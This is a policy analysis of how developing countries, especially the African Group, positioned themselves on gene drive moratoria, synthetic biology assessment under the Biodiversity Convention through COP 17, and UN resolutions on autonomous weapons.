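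Malaria does not fully explain the African Group's position, because support for gene drives did not consistently follow the number of cases. Nigeria fits the explanation, since it has more cases than any other country in WHO's African Region. But South Africa, which is near the bottom of the same ranking, helped to present the Group's position. Madagascar is the only African state that journalists heard was in favour of a moratorium, though malaria is common there and cases have recently risen sharply. Malaria also cannot explain why the African Group resisted the emphasis on genome editing, or why the Malawian spokesman talked about farmers and crop pests.

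Opponents also doubted the benefit of gene drives. Saez reports Sirinathsinghji's warning that a drive might reduce mosquito numbers only temporarily. People who are bitten less often lose some of their immunity, so they could fall more seriously ill if the mosquitoes recovered. Sirinathsinghji said this had happened after pesticide campaigns in West Africa in the 1950s and 1960s. Another species that carries the disease might also replace the first. ETC Group pointed out that Paraguay and Sri Lanka had eliminated malaria with existing methods. These are good reasons to test a drive thoroughly but weaker reasons to rule out testing, since field data would help to answer some of them.

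Existing methods of malaria control have improved since 2018. Twenty-five African countries were giving children the first malaria vaccine by August 2026, and a study in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi found that it had lowered a child's chance of dying by about an eighth (allAfrica, *Five Years On, Africa Sees Results from Malaria Vaccine*, 2026). Burkina Faso's reported malaria deaths fell by 44% between 2024 and 2025, to just under 2,000 (allAfrica, *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden*, 2026). Clinics probably miss many deaths, since researchers who worked on gene drives there have put the yearly toll at close to 30,000. New tools are still needed, though less than when the African Group took its position.

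### African scientists and regulators

In the 1990s few African countries had genetically modified crops in the field or an agency to regulate them, and environment officials such as Egziabher shaped the African position. By 2018 several governments had biosafety agencies and laboratories whose staff attended the talks. Ebegba and Traoré, who both ran such institutions, had reason to believe that their countries could judge a release for themselves, and a moratorium would have taken that judgement away.

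Some also had colleagues involved in the research. Target Malaria, a non-profit consortium that began at Imperial College London, had teams in Burkina Faso, Mali and Uganda. Its Burkinabe partner, the Research Institute in Health Sciences, had taken part since 2012. When Ebegba complained that "our scientists" would be unable to work, he could have been thinking of Africans who already had projects. No comparable African group had been working on terminator seeds.

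This capacity was unevenly spread. In decision 14/19, the parties recognised that developing countries with limited experience or resources may find synthetic biology hard to assess. At the same conference, Kenya asked for help with detecting modified organisms, and South Africa complained that too few biosafety projects were getting funding. Mayet and colleagues argue that only South Africa had any real ability to assess even the older kinds of modified organism. They probably underrate countries such as Burkina Faso, which had overseen modified cotton for years, but most African governments had never approved the release of any modified organism.

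Growing capacity therefore better explains the views of the countries that spoke than the views of those that stayed silent. When countries negotiate as a bloc, a few delegations with expertise and firm opinions can set the position for the whole group, as Ethiopia did in the 1990s with the opposite result.

### Foundation money

Critics explained the African Group's position more simply, as the result of donor influence. Mariam Mayet, who directs the African Centre for Biodiversity, said in Sharm el-Sheikh that African governments had fallen from grace "at the altar of the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation". The foundation and the Open Philanthropy Project were Target Malaria's two core funders. The Wellcome Trust, the European Commission and Uganda's health ministry also contributed.

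Mayet and colleagues say the Gates Foundation had committed a total of $75 million to Target Malaria by 2016, and that it also paid for around 35 African delegates to attend the talks. They also say the African Union drew up its position with sympathetic regulators and scientists and kept civil society out. The foundation's funding of Target Malaria is publicly known, but the number of delegates is much less certain, because Mayet and colleagues give no source for it and nobody without a stake in the dispute seems to have confirmed it.

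There is stronger evidence that the foundation influenced the Convention's discussions. It paid a public relations firm, Emerging Ag, about $1.6 million for work that included recruiting scientists who favoured gene drives to take part in the Convention's online forum on synthetic biology. This became public in 2017 through emails that campaigners obtained under freedom of information law. The foundation had also spent about $10 million on a network that trained African biosafety regulators, so its money paid for some of the growth in African expertise.

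That does not show that the money changed anyone's vote. Poorer countries routinely depend on outside funding to attend such meetings, and in Sharm el-Sheikh Norway, Germany, the EU and others pledged money to the Convention's fund for this purpose. European donors had also paid for programmes that helped African governments write strict biosafety laws, so dismissing the African position of 2018 because of its funding would mean treating the earlier position the same way. Foundations also tend to fund people who already agree with them, and delegates from countries with a heavy malaria burden had their own reason to want a new way of fighting the disease.

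These influences are hard to separate because they reinforced each other. Malaria made African governments interested, foundations paid for the research, and the research created African experts who had a reason to defend it. Health and scientific ambition probably mattered most, since they match what officials said in public and help explain why Nigeria in particular took the lead. Foundation money probably helped African governments argue their position more forcefully and prepare it better. In both periods, African governments also wanted to decide for themselves. The Protocol had let them do so by refusing a technology that others wanted to sell them, but a moratorium would have let other governments stop them from using one.

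### Dissent in Africa

Nearly 40 organisations signed a statement, ETC Group's *Do Not Betray Africa on SynBio and Gene Drives* (2018), saying that Nigeria and South Africa did not represent them. The signatories included regional farmers' networks from West, Central and southern Africa, church and indigenous groups, and more than a dozen Nigerian organisations. They recalled that African delegates had once defended the continent against terminator seeds, and they refused to be "lab-rats" for Target Malaria.

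Supporters of a moratorium argued mainly that most African countries were still struggling to regulate ordinary modified crops, and that a gene drive would be harder to assess and impossible to keep within one country. African governments had themselves made a similar argument in the 1990s. Supporters also disputed that local people had agreed. ETC Group said that nobody had properly consulted the villages where Target Malaria planned to release mosquitoes, but Target Malaria denied this.

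The campaign groups that signed the statement showed that the African Group's new position had serious opposition within Africa, though neither their statement nor one by a government delegation establishes what most Africans thought. Seven years later, similar opposition had more success in Burkina Faso.

### Burkina Faso's releases and the end of Target Malaria there

On 1 July 2019, Target Malaria released several thousand genetically modified male mosquitoes in the village of Bana. This was Africa's first such release, according to Springer Nature Research Communities' *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa*. The males had no gene drive and were sterile, so they could not pass on their modification. Male mosquitoes do not bite. Target Malaria wanted to practise its methods and to see how long the insects lived and how far they flew.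 The modified males died sooner and flew less far than ordinary ones.

The next step was a male mosquito that fathers almost only sons. These males were fertile, so the trait could persist for some generations, but they still had no gene drive to spread it. Burkina Faso's biosafety and environmental agencies approved their release in July 2025. According to Target Malaria (2025), the villages and an ethics committee had also agreed. On 11 August the team released about 16,000 of them in the village of Souroukoudingan.

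A week later police raided the research institute. Kupferschmidt (2025), in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*, reports that police sealed offices and laboratories and searched staff and their cars for mosquitoes. On 22 August the research ministry announced it had ended all of Target Malaria's activities in the country. The institute's scientists killed their remaining mosquitoes, and the government sent a team to spray the village with insecticide.

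APAnews' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* (2025) reports that a local coalition that monitors biotechnology had strongly criticised the release. New scientific evidence probably did not cause the reversal, since the biosafety agency had approved the release only five weeks earlier, and the ministry that ended the project supervises that agency. The military government that has ruled Burkina Faso since 2022 is suspicious of Western involvement, and a project with American funding and a London headquarters was an obvious target.

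The episode makes it harder to believe that foundation money simply bought African support. Burkina Faso had hosted one of the project's main teams for 13 years, yet in 2025 the government shut it down within days, though no moratorium required it to. The episode also shows that a bloc's position in a treaty meeting can be a poor guide to what one of its members will do later. In 2018 the director of the country's biosafety laboratory had urged the world to let the scientists work.

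### The 2025 votes on synthetic biology

Campaigners tried again for a moratorium in October 2025, at the congress of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) in Abu Dhabi. IUCN's members are governments and private organisations, and its policies do not bind states. Motion 133, titled as a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species, lost by a single vote, according to Beyond GM (2025), which supported the motion. Opponents agree that the vote was close.

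A delegate could have supported Motion 133 without wanting a complete halt. A later draft, IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), kept the title but called on members "to only consider" releases under certain conditions, much as COP 14 had done in decision 14/19.

Members did adopt a general policy on synthetic biology, Motion 87, on 14 October (IUCN, *6th Sitting vote results*, 2025). Revive & Restore, which promotes biotechnology in conservation, reports in *Innovation Wins* (2025) that 88% of the vote was in favour and presents the outcome as a victory for innovation. IUCN (2025) says the policy neither supports nor opposes synthetic biology. The policy calls for precaution and case-by-case decisions that consider, among other things, the free, prior and informed consent of indigenous peoples and local communities.

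These votes are a poor guide to what governments would accept at a COP. IUCN's members in 2025 included 92 states and more than 1,200 non-governmental organisations, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* (2025). IUCN can also adopt a policy by majority, while a COP needs consensus.

### Guidance on assessing the risks

In 2018, the Convention's parties asked for risk assessments of gene drives when few governments knew how to do them. Assessors of modified crops often rely on small field trials, but a small trial of a gene drive could become a full release if a few insects escaped.

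The Protocol's parties set up an expert group on the question at the same conference. In December 2022 they agreed to have guidance written, and on 30 October 2024, in Cali, Colombia, they welcomed the result in a decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk assessment and risk management* (2024). The guidance is voluntary and includes a section on the precautionary approach. The African Group had supported such guidance in Sharm el-Sheikh. A government that follows the guidance can meet the first condition in paragraph 11, but it still has to decide for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

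## Synthetic biology: from moratorium proposals to a dispute over assessment

Gene drives are part of a broader discussion of synthetic biology that the Convention's parties have held since 2010. The discussion began with calls for a moratorium on releasing synthetic organisms. By 2026 governments were arguing about whether experts should keep assessing the technology under the Convention, with developing countries on both sides.

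### Calls for a moratorium, 2010 to 2014

In May 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American research centre, announced the first cell controlled by a synthetic genome. Its scientists had assembled a copy of one bacterium's DNA from synthesised pieces and put it into a cell of a related species, and the cell then grew and divided. Campaigners, including ETC Group, called for a moratorium on releasing such organisms.

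COP 10, which met in Nagoya that October, dealt with the question mainly in its decision on biofuels, X/37, because companies were engineering microbes to make fuel. The parties urged governments to apply the precautionary approach to the field release of "synthetic life, cell, or genome". They also acknowledged that each party was entitled to suspend such releases under its own law.

The parties confirmed only that each government could hold off on releases if it chose, much as the Protocol lets an importing country refuse a shipment. They did not ask every government to do so, as they would have with a moratorium, so a government that wanted to allow releases lost nothing by agreeing.

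In March 2012 more than 100 organisations called for a moratorium on the release and commercial use of synthetic organisms until governments had written rules for them. COP 11, held in Hyderabad that October, did not adopt a moratorium. It urged parties to take a precautionary approach to "threats of significant reduction or loss of biological diversity" from synthetic biology, wording that the Convention on Biological Diversity's *New and emerging issues* repeats. Parties were to do this in line with their own laws and other international obligations, and a government that saw no significant threat could carry on as before.

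The Hyderabad wording broadened the subject because it covered "organisms, components and products", while the Protocol is mainly about living organisms. The difference matters to farmers. In 2013 the drug company Sanofi began using engineered yeast to make artemisinin, the basis of the main malaria drugs, which farmers in China and East Africa had supplied by growing sweet wormwood. Because the yeast stays in a tank, a moratorium on release would neither have protected those farmers nor kept the drug from malaria patients. Developing countries therefore stood to both gain and lose from synthetic biology well before gene drives reached the agenda.

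On 16 October 2014, the day before COP 12 closed in Pyeongchang, South Korea, a working group was still considering the draft decision on synthetic biology, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *COP 12 and NP COP/MOP Highlights* (2014). In the final text, decision XII/24, the parties urged governments to have effective systems for regulating releases and to approve field trials only after appropriate risk assessments. They also urged governments to study the effects on biodiversity and, where appropriate, on health, food security and livelihoods. The COP set up an expert group to continue the work.

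The decision was looser than the one on terminator seeds because it did not specify what a risk assessment had to show before a trial could go ahead.

The three decisions do not record which governments wanted a moratorium or which objected. An article that Third World Network (2014) circulated describes ten days of hard negotiation between developing countries and a small group of wealthy states with biotechnology industries. As a campaigner's summary, it may make developing countries sound more united than they were. It is reasonable evidence that many wanted stricter wording, but it doesn't show how many wanted a complete halt to releases.

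A moratorium was probably harder to win than in 2000 because it would have covered so much more. Terminator technology was a single trait, while synthetic biology included medicines, fuels, food ingredients and research tools, and a government that disliked one of these might well want another.

Campaigners still considered the 2014 decision a landmark. *Synthetic Biology and the CBD* (2016), by the International Civil Society Working Group on Synthetic Biology, called the Convention the only international body dealing with how to govern the field. If so, no other international body was in a position to adopt a stronger decision.

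### Looking ahead for new risks

Risk assessment starts when someone applies to release a particular organism. By then the developer has worked on it for years, and the regulator may never have seen anything like it. Horizon scanning is meant to start earlier, by regularly reviewing new technical developments to spot those that need assessment. In 2018 the parties agreed that such a review was needed, in the same decision that dealt with gene drives.

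The parties set up the assessment process in December 2022 at COP 15, in decision 15/31. Governments, researchers and others sent in information and discussed it in an online forum. The Convention's Secretariat summarized the results, and a group of experts from several disciplines chose the developments that most needed attention and assessed them. Its findings went to the Convention's scientific advisers, who could recommend action to the next COP.

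The group assessed five topics, including the use of artificial intelligence and machine learning in synthetic biology, according to Third World Network, which supports the process. AI was therefore on the Convention's agenda before the 2026 talks.

Horizon scanning is precautionary in its timing, since it looks for harm before it appears, but it imposes no restrictions or new duties, even on developers whose work the experts flag. It mainly helps governments that cannot follow the research themselves. A small environment ministry with no molecular biologists could learn from the group's report that companies were working on, say, a vaccine that spreads between animals, and form a view before an application arrived.

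Screening new developments for assessment costs money, and whoever does it has to decide how speculative a development can be and still be worth an expert's time. Governments that want fewer rules also have reason to worry that topics listed as "needing assessment" will later be treated as needing regulation.

### The turn to capacity and technology

COP 16, in Cali, cut the process back on 1 November 2024. In decision 16/21, the parties replaced the multidisciplinary group with a new expert group and gave it a different mix of tasks. The new group was to identify the current and potential benefits of synthetic biology and the likely good and bad effects of the newest developments, and to advise on sharing skills and technology. The parties also ordered an action plan on building capacity and transferring technology, according to a later note from the Convention on Biological Diversity.

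They still supported precaution, which the Convention on Biological Diversity text re-emphasises in its preamble. But the practical work was now as much about helping countries use synthetic biology as about finding out whether it was dangerous.

Developing countries had a legal basis for wanting this. Articles 16 and 19 of the Convention promise them access to technology and a share of the benefits from biotechnology, and few had received much of either. The draft action plan that governments negotiated in 2026 lists laboratories, regional research centres, scholarships, open-source tools and cheaper licences for non-commercial research. It would also simplify imports of research supplies. A country could consistently want both the right to refuse imports and cheaper reagents for its own scientists.

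Capacity can also serve precaution. Third World Network's *Assessment and regulatory capacity* (2026) argues that the plan should concentrate on assessment and regulation, because a government that cannot judge an organism cannot make a sovereign decision about it. But a plan that funds "capacity" without specifying which kind could produce laboratories for making organisms or for checking them, since both need much of the same equipment, though different staff, budgets and instructions.

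It could also produce neither, because the plan is voluntary and its funding is uncertain. The morning after the parties adopted decision 16/21, their meeting lost its quorum and stopped before they could adopt the decisions on mobilising resources and on the Convention's financial mechanism (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2024). Governments resumed the talks in Rome months later.

Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that rich countries missed their target of raising at least $20 billion a year for nature by 2025. It also reports that the Cali Fund, which COP 16 created so that users of genetic data would pay for the nature it came from, was nearly empty after two years. A government that accepts weaker oversight in return for technology and finance may therefore receive neither.

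### The expert group of 2026

The new expert group met in May 2026 and had trouble agreeing on what it should assess. In its report, members noted a lack of clarity about which applications counted as synthetic biology (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2026). The parties' very broad working definition from 2016 covers any new combination of science, technology and engineering that makes it easier to understand, design, make or modify genetic material and living things. A modified maize plant, an engineered microbe that digests plastic and a computer model of a protein could all fall within it.

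The group picked five priority areas:

- artificial intelligence and computational biology
- clean-up of pollution and related environmental uses
- artificial cells, synthetic genomes and artificial biochemical pathways
- applications for use in conservation
- engineering of microbiomes, the communities of microbes that live in soil, water and animals

The fullest account of what followed is *CBD* by Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2026), published by Third World Network. Both want strict assessment. They call the group's report a "stark reality check" because it lists few current benefits to biodiversity and a wide range of possible risks, and some members disputed even those few benefits.

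The draft decision that governments then negotiated partly supports Sirinathsinghji and Lim. It notes the benefits but adds that the examples are illustrative and that the experts had not assessed them. However, Sirinathsinghji and Lim report that the group saw a need for a more robust and precautionary process, whereas the draft mentions only, in square brackets, "further work to strengthen methodologies and scientific approaches".

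### Who wanted what in Nairobi

The Convention's scientific advisers discussed the report and the draft action plan in Nairobi from 27 July to 1 August 2026. The advisers are government delegates, so the meeting served as a first round of negotiations for COP 17.

On 28 July the African Group called for the action plan to go ahead, with money to build capacity in the region. It also wanted fair access to the technology and its benefits. India raised benefit-sharing too, and asked for precaution. The Pacific island states wanted robust assessment in line with a precautionary approach, funds for developing countries, and the free, prior and informed consent of indigenous peoples and local communities. Egypt, Costa Rica and Russia also asked for precaution, and wanted horizon scanning to continue.

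These demands were compatible, and several governments made more than one of them. Governments mainly disagreed over whether to create another expert group, since the existing one's mandate was ending. The table combines the speeches and written statements that Sirinathsinghji and Lim list.

| Position on a new expert group | Developing countries | Others |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | Colombia, Cuba, Egypt, Mexico, Morocco, Peru, South Africa, Tanzania | Belgium, the EU, Germany, Japan, Lithuania, Sweden, Switzerland |
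| Against | Argentina, Panama, Zimbabwe | Australia, New Zealand |

Panama said that the group was neither a useful process nor a responsible use of resources, and Argentina did not want new obligations or tasks. Argentina and Australia had belonged to the Miami Group in the Protocol talks, and New Zealand had tried to loosen the terminator decision, so their position was unsurprising.

Zimbabwe's vote against the expert group was surprising, because its import ban on modified crops might have suggested that it would want international experts to look for risks. Its reasons are not on record, but it may have thought that it could refuse modified organisms without an expert group's help, or that the money would do more good elsewhere.

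South Africa grows modified crops on a large scale and had spoken against a gene drive moratorium, as had the African Group as a whole in 2018, yet it wanted the expert group. In 2026 the African Group's members took opposite sides, which may be why their joint statement concentrated on capacity and finance, where they agreed.

More governments spoke for the group than against it, and a majority vote might have created it, although most parties are on neither list. The consensus rule, which had protected the terminator moratorium, here helped the opponents. An expert group ends when its mandate does, so its supporters needed everyone's agreement to replace it.

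Delegates moved the argument to a smaller negotiating group with chairs from Italy and Namibia. The group spent three of its four sessions on the action plan, which one developing country, unnamed in the account, wanted to block from the start. Others added more text on assessing and monitoring risks and removed some passages about expanding commercial use. The last session, on the decision itself, was more heated.

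*CBD SBSTTA-28*, by Target Malaria, which has an interest in lighter rules, reports that delegates repeatedly defended case-by-case, science-based assessment but still disagreed over precaution and horizon scanning. The two accounts describe the same dispute but differ on which side was reasonable.

The bargaining was also hard to follow for countries with few delegates. At the closing session, Fiji said that its small delegation was spread thinly across the talks and had little chance to discuss synthetic biology, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. Australia pointed out that delegates had never reached the last part of the action plan. Every party could attend, but a government with three delegates cannot cover a dozen simultaneous negotiations, so it has less influence than its one vote suggests.

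### The draft that went to Yerevan

The Convention on Biological Diversity draft of 1 August shows how little governments had settled.

| Issue | Wording for more oversight | Alternatives in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution | "Urges" parties to take a precautionary approach to research, releases and use | "Reminds" them instead, adds "science-based", or drops the paragraph |
| Expert group | Creates one, to report before COP 18 | States that a new group is "not necessary" at present |
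| Horizon scanning | Recognises its importance and has experts review the method | Leaves it out |
| Method of assessment | Experts develop a common method and apply it | Leaves it out |
| Action plan | Includes regular scanning, assessment and regulation | Leaves those parts out, and "takes note of" the plan instead of adopting it |

The paragraph on precaution is broader than the 2018 one on gene drives because it covers research and development as well as release, which may explain why it was in brackets. Elsewhere in the same draft, governments had accepted precaution, as stated in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, as a guiding principle of the action plan, without brackets. They agreed to precaution in a voluntary plan that each country would apply for itself, but not to an instruction to governments to apply it to their laboratories.

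The proposed method of assessment was potentially the most useful proposal. Experts would have judged the quality of the evidence, chosen a baseline for comparison, and considered long-term and irreversible effects and who would bear them. If a company offered an engineered microbe to clean up oil spills, for example, the experts would compare it with existing clean-up methods, and with doing nothing, before judging whether its benefits were real. The method would test campaigners' claims as well as companies', so a government could support it without having decided that synthetic biology was dangerous. Opponents could reply that the Protocol already had guidance on risk assessment and that a second method would duplicate it.

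One piece of work was free of brackets, a review of everything done on synthetic biology under the Convention since 2010. The Secretariat would look for gaps and duplication and finish in time for COP 19, which should fall in 2030 because COP 18 is due in Quito in 2028. Both sides could accept the review because it might lead to either a stronger process or a smaller one. But it would cover the Convention's own past work, so without an expert group in the meantime, nobody would be responsible for assessing new technology.

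Norway told the closing session that, as a fallback, the online forum could continue even without an expert group. Governments and scientists would still exchange information, but nobody would be responsible for judging it.

### What Yerevan decided

COP 17 opened in Yerevan on 19 October 2026. The Secretariat had assured Fiji that the entire text would be open for negotiation there, so even the unbracketed parts could change. Most of the attention went to funding, particularly whether emerging economies should join the list of donors.

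The parties did adopt a decision on synthetic biology, which the Convention on Biological Diversity lists in its closing announcement. The announcement does not show whether opponents accepted a new expert group or supporters dropped the proposal, so the draft is evidence of what governments wanted in August but does not establish what they agreed in October.

A comparison of the two texts should start with paragraph 8, on the expert group, because several other clauses depend on it. If the parties kept that paragraph, Argentina, Panama and Zimbabwe gave way, and the terms of reference will show what they got in return, perhaps a shorter list of topics. If the parties deleted it without replacing it, the opponents got most of what they wanted, though the text will not record this. The verb in the paragraph on precaution matters less, because parties have urged precaution on synthetic biology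 since 2010 and doing so again would add little unless the paragraph still covered research.

### What the AI topic covers

The Nairobi draft kept only two of the expert group's five priority areas as named options: AI and computational biology, and applications for conservation. Both were in brackets, next to a placeholder for "one subject only". Negotiators in Yerevan could therefore have dropped AI without anyone arguing that it was harmless.

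AI models used to design or study living things can now propose proteins that do not exist in nature, predict what a change to a gene will do, and suggest whole genomes. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to write genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked in the laboratory. Such tools could help scientists design an enzyme that breaks down plastic. They could also let people produce organisms faster than regulators can assess them, with traits that have no natural counterpart for comparison.

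Governments had not agreed on how to describe the topic. One bracketed version is "artificial intelligence and computational biology", and the other is their "convergence" with synthetic biology. Both are limited to "the context of the Convention", though the first sounds wider. The Convention aims to conserve biodiversity, use it sustainably and share the benefits fairly, and under either version the experts would ask how AI-designed biology might affect those aims.

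They would not consider AI systems in general. The draft does not limit computing power or a model's abilities, require AI developers to test their models, or provide for stopping their work. The topic also excludes AI used for cyberattacks, weapons or persuasion, and people losing control of an AI system, unless that loss of control somehow affected biodiversity through synthetic biology.

Even the danger of AI-assisted pandemics fits badly within the Convention, which can consider risks to human health but starts from harm to nature. A pathogen that infects only people might do little harm to nature. The Secretariat's planned review would map the work of other bodies, including the World Health Organization and the treaty against biological weapons, which deal with such threats more directly.

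An expert group would also have no power to restrict anything. It could report that certain design tools were risky, and the scientific advisers could pass this on, but governments would still need a consensus to adopt even a recommendation that carried no penalties.

Support for the expert group is therefore weak evidence of support for limits on AI. A delegation could back the group because it worried about engineered insects and have no view on AI. Some governments also wanted AI for themselves. Under the draft action plan, developing countries would get help with computing facilities for biology, such as artificial intelligence, software and servers. Governments had yet to agree on adopting the plan, but nobody had put brackets around that part.

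## Autonomous weapons: developing countries and a ban within AI

The Convention considered AI only as a tool for biology, but governments have debated one use of AI in its own right, autonomous weapons, since 2013. An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, from the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA, defines the term in much this way. A drone does not qualify while a remote pilot chooses each target, but it might after a software update, which makes any ban hard to verify.

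Most developing countries want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Such a treaty would restrain the states that make and use them, so support for it is a better test of attitudes to limits on development than support for the Protocol, which mainly controls imports. The treaty would also come fairly early. Activists say that drones that can strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflicts, but armies have not yet deployed them widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

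### Prohibiting some systems and regulating the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. The International Committee of the Red Cross set out a detailed version in 2021. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the user cannot adequately predict. It would limit what kinds of target the others could attack and where and for how long they could operate, and would require a person to supervise them and be able to switch them off.

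A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles could remain legal under these rules, because the crew knows what it will shoot at and can turn it off. A drone that searches a town for anyone who resembles a fighter would be illegal, however accurate it was.

In March 2023, the United States and six allies, including Japan and the United Kingdom, proposed milder draft articles that explained how the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. Those laws already forbid attacks on civilians, so a state could accept the draft and give up little that it was legally free to do.

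### Who asked for a treaty

Pakistan was the first country to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, at the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013. American drones had struck its territory hundreds of times by then. Ecuador, Egypt, Cuba, Ghana, Bolivia and Zimbabwe followed by the end of 2015. By 2020, 30 governments had called for a ban, and the only European ones were Austria and the Holy See. China was on the list, but it wanted to ban only the weapons' use, which would have left it free to develop them.

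In April 2018 the African Group told delegates in Geneva that weapons outside human control should be banned. Seven months later it opposed a moratorium on gene drives. The two positions are consistent, because African governments hoped gene drives would save lives in their own countries and had no comparable hopes for autonomous weapons.

Regional groups then took up the demand. In February 2023, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries met in Costa Rica and endorsed the Belén Communiqué, which calls for the "urgent negotiation" of a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The Caribbean Community adopted a declaration in Trinidad and Tobago that September, and West African states issued a communiqué in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024. The texts are not binding, but they gave small foreign ministries an agreed position to take to the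 UN.

Austria has led the effort in the UN General Assembly, with support mostly from developing countries. About 20 of the 31 sponsors of its 2025 resolution were developing countries, according to the list in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. Most of these were from Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. Only two, Cabo Verde and Sierra Leone, were African, so Africa has been much less prominent here than in the biosafety talks.

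### The votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and has voted on the subject every year since. Disarmament resolutions go first to a committee of all member states and then to the full Assembly. The table shows the full Assembly's votes, with G-77 members and China counted as developing countries.

| Date | For | Against | Abstaining | Developing countries against | Developing countries abstaining |
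|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | India, Mali | China, Iran, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria, United Arab Emirates |
| 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | North Korea | China, Fiji, India, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia, Syria |
| 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Burundi, North Korea | Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia |

The country lists come from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), Human Rights Watch (2024) and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. In October 2026 the First Committee passed a fourth resolution with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

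The developing countries that voted were therefore close to unanimous. Another 26 countries, mostly small or poor, did not vote in 2023, but not voting is weak evidence of opposition. Sierra Leone, for example, did not vote but hosted the West African conference four months later.

The few that did not vote in favour had different reasons. China and Iran build military drones. Mali and Niger make few weapons, but their military governments had recently moved closer to Russia, which opposed the resolution. Argentina had called for a ban in 2016 and voted in favour in 2023, then abstained in 2025 under a new president who had aligned the country with the United States.

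A vote in favour did not commit a government to a treaty. The 2023 resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the United States supported it while saying the time was not right to negotiate binding rules. The 2024 resolution arranged talks in New York. The 2025 resolution called on governments in Geneva to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", but arranged no further talks in New York. In September 2025 only 42 states joined a statement in Geneva saying they were ready to negotiate. By November 2026 about 100 states supported binding rules, which is a better measure of demand for a treaty than the 160 or so that vote for the resolutions.

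### India and other states with arms programmes

India called for a complete ban on terminator seeds in 2000, but it opposed the first resolution on autonomous weapons. It abstained on the second and voted for the third.

India (2024) explained its abstention by arguing that talks in New York would duplicate those already under way in Geneva, where governments could balance "military necessity and humanitarian imperatives". It also objected to references to human rights law, and wanted governments to agree on definitions first. A year later India (2025) thanked the sponsors for trying to accommodate its concerns. It still abstained on a paragraph about human rights law, as did eight other states in the committee, according to vote counts from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group.

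India's view seems to have changed less than its votes. In 2025 it still wanted to keep discussions of autonomous weapons in Geneva, and the sponsors had dropped the New York talks that India disliked. MP-IDSA describes India as favouring flexible, voluntary commitments.

India applies similar reasoning to landmines. It says it supports a world without them, but it keeps them to defend its long borders. It has suspended only their export, which a government that expects to fight a neighbour will find easier to give up than their use.

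Iran has abstained each year. In 2023 it objected that the resolution did not define the weapons clearly and brought in human rights. On a separate resolution about military AI, it claimed that every state has a right to develop and use new technologies and that a few countries must not monopolise them (UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025)). Some African officials had made much the same argument against a gene drive moratorium, though they were defending medical research. Demands for fair access to a technology can weaken support for limits on it.

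Some countries with arms programmes still support limits on autonomous weapons. Brazil, which has a substantial arms industry, was among the countries that proposed treaty negotiations in 2026. Pakistan makes and imports armed drones but has supported a ban from the start, perhaps because a richer India could outspend it in a race for autonomous weapons.

Fear of attack also affected how rich countries voted. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania all abstained in 2024, as did Ukraine, which was using drones heavily against Russia. Türkiye, a large exporter of armed drones, has abstained every year.

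### Why states without such weapons favour limits

A country that does not make autonomous weapons gives up little by supporting a ban, and a ban might protect it. Its army could not match a major power's weapons, and its people could become targets. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) lists Sudan among the conflicts where the use of such weapons has caused alarm. The resolutions also warn that armed groups may acquire them, which would be a serious danger for governments that already face insurgencies.

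The same governments' votes on older weapons support this explanation. Pakistan, Egypt and Cuba were among the first to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. *First Committee, 28th meeting* (UN General Assembly, 2023) records that all three abstained on 1 November 2023 on a resolution supporting the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines. Cuba told the committee it could not give up mines while the United States remained hostile. Egypt said the treaty neglected the legitimate military uses of mines, especially for countries with long borders.

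Their humanitarian arguments may still have been sincere. Egypt has suffered from millions of mines left over from the Second World War, and its delegate complained that the treaty did not oblige the states that had laid the mines to remove them. But the three governments were much more willing to ban a weapon they did not rely on than one they did.

Nuclear-armed states behaved similarly in 2025, when the General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems that include AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, and six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

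Support for a ban on autonomous weapons could therefore fall as the weapons become cheaper. Several African governments have bought armed drones from Türkiye or China to use against insurgents. An army with too few trained pilots might want drones that choose their own targets, and its government might then begin to argue as India does.

### How consensus in Geneva favours the producers

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary bombs. Its 128 parties make decisions by consensus, as the biodiversity COP does. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014.

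Under consensus rules, a country that produces autonomous weapons can delay a treaty without defeating it in a vote. All parties must agree to open negotiations, adopt a text and renew the mandate of the group that drafts it. Treaty supporters know that insisting on strong wording could end the talks, so they settle for something weaker. Meanwhile, the producers keep developing the weapons because no specific rule yet forbids it.

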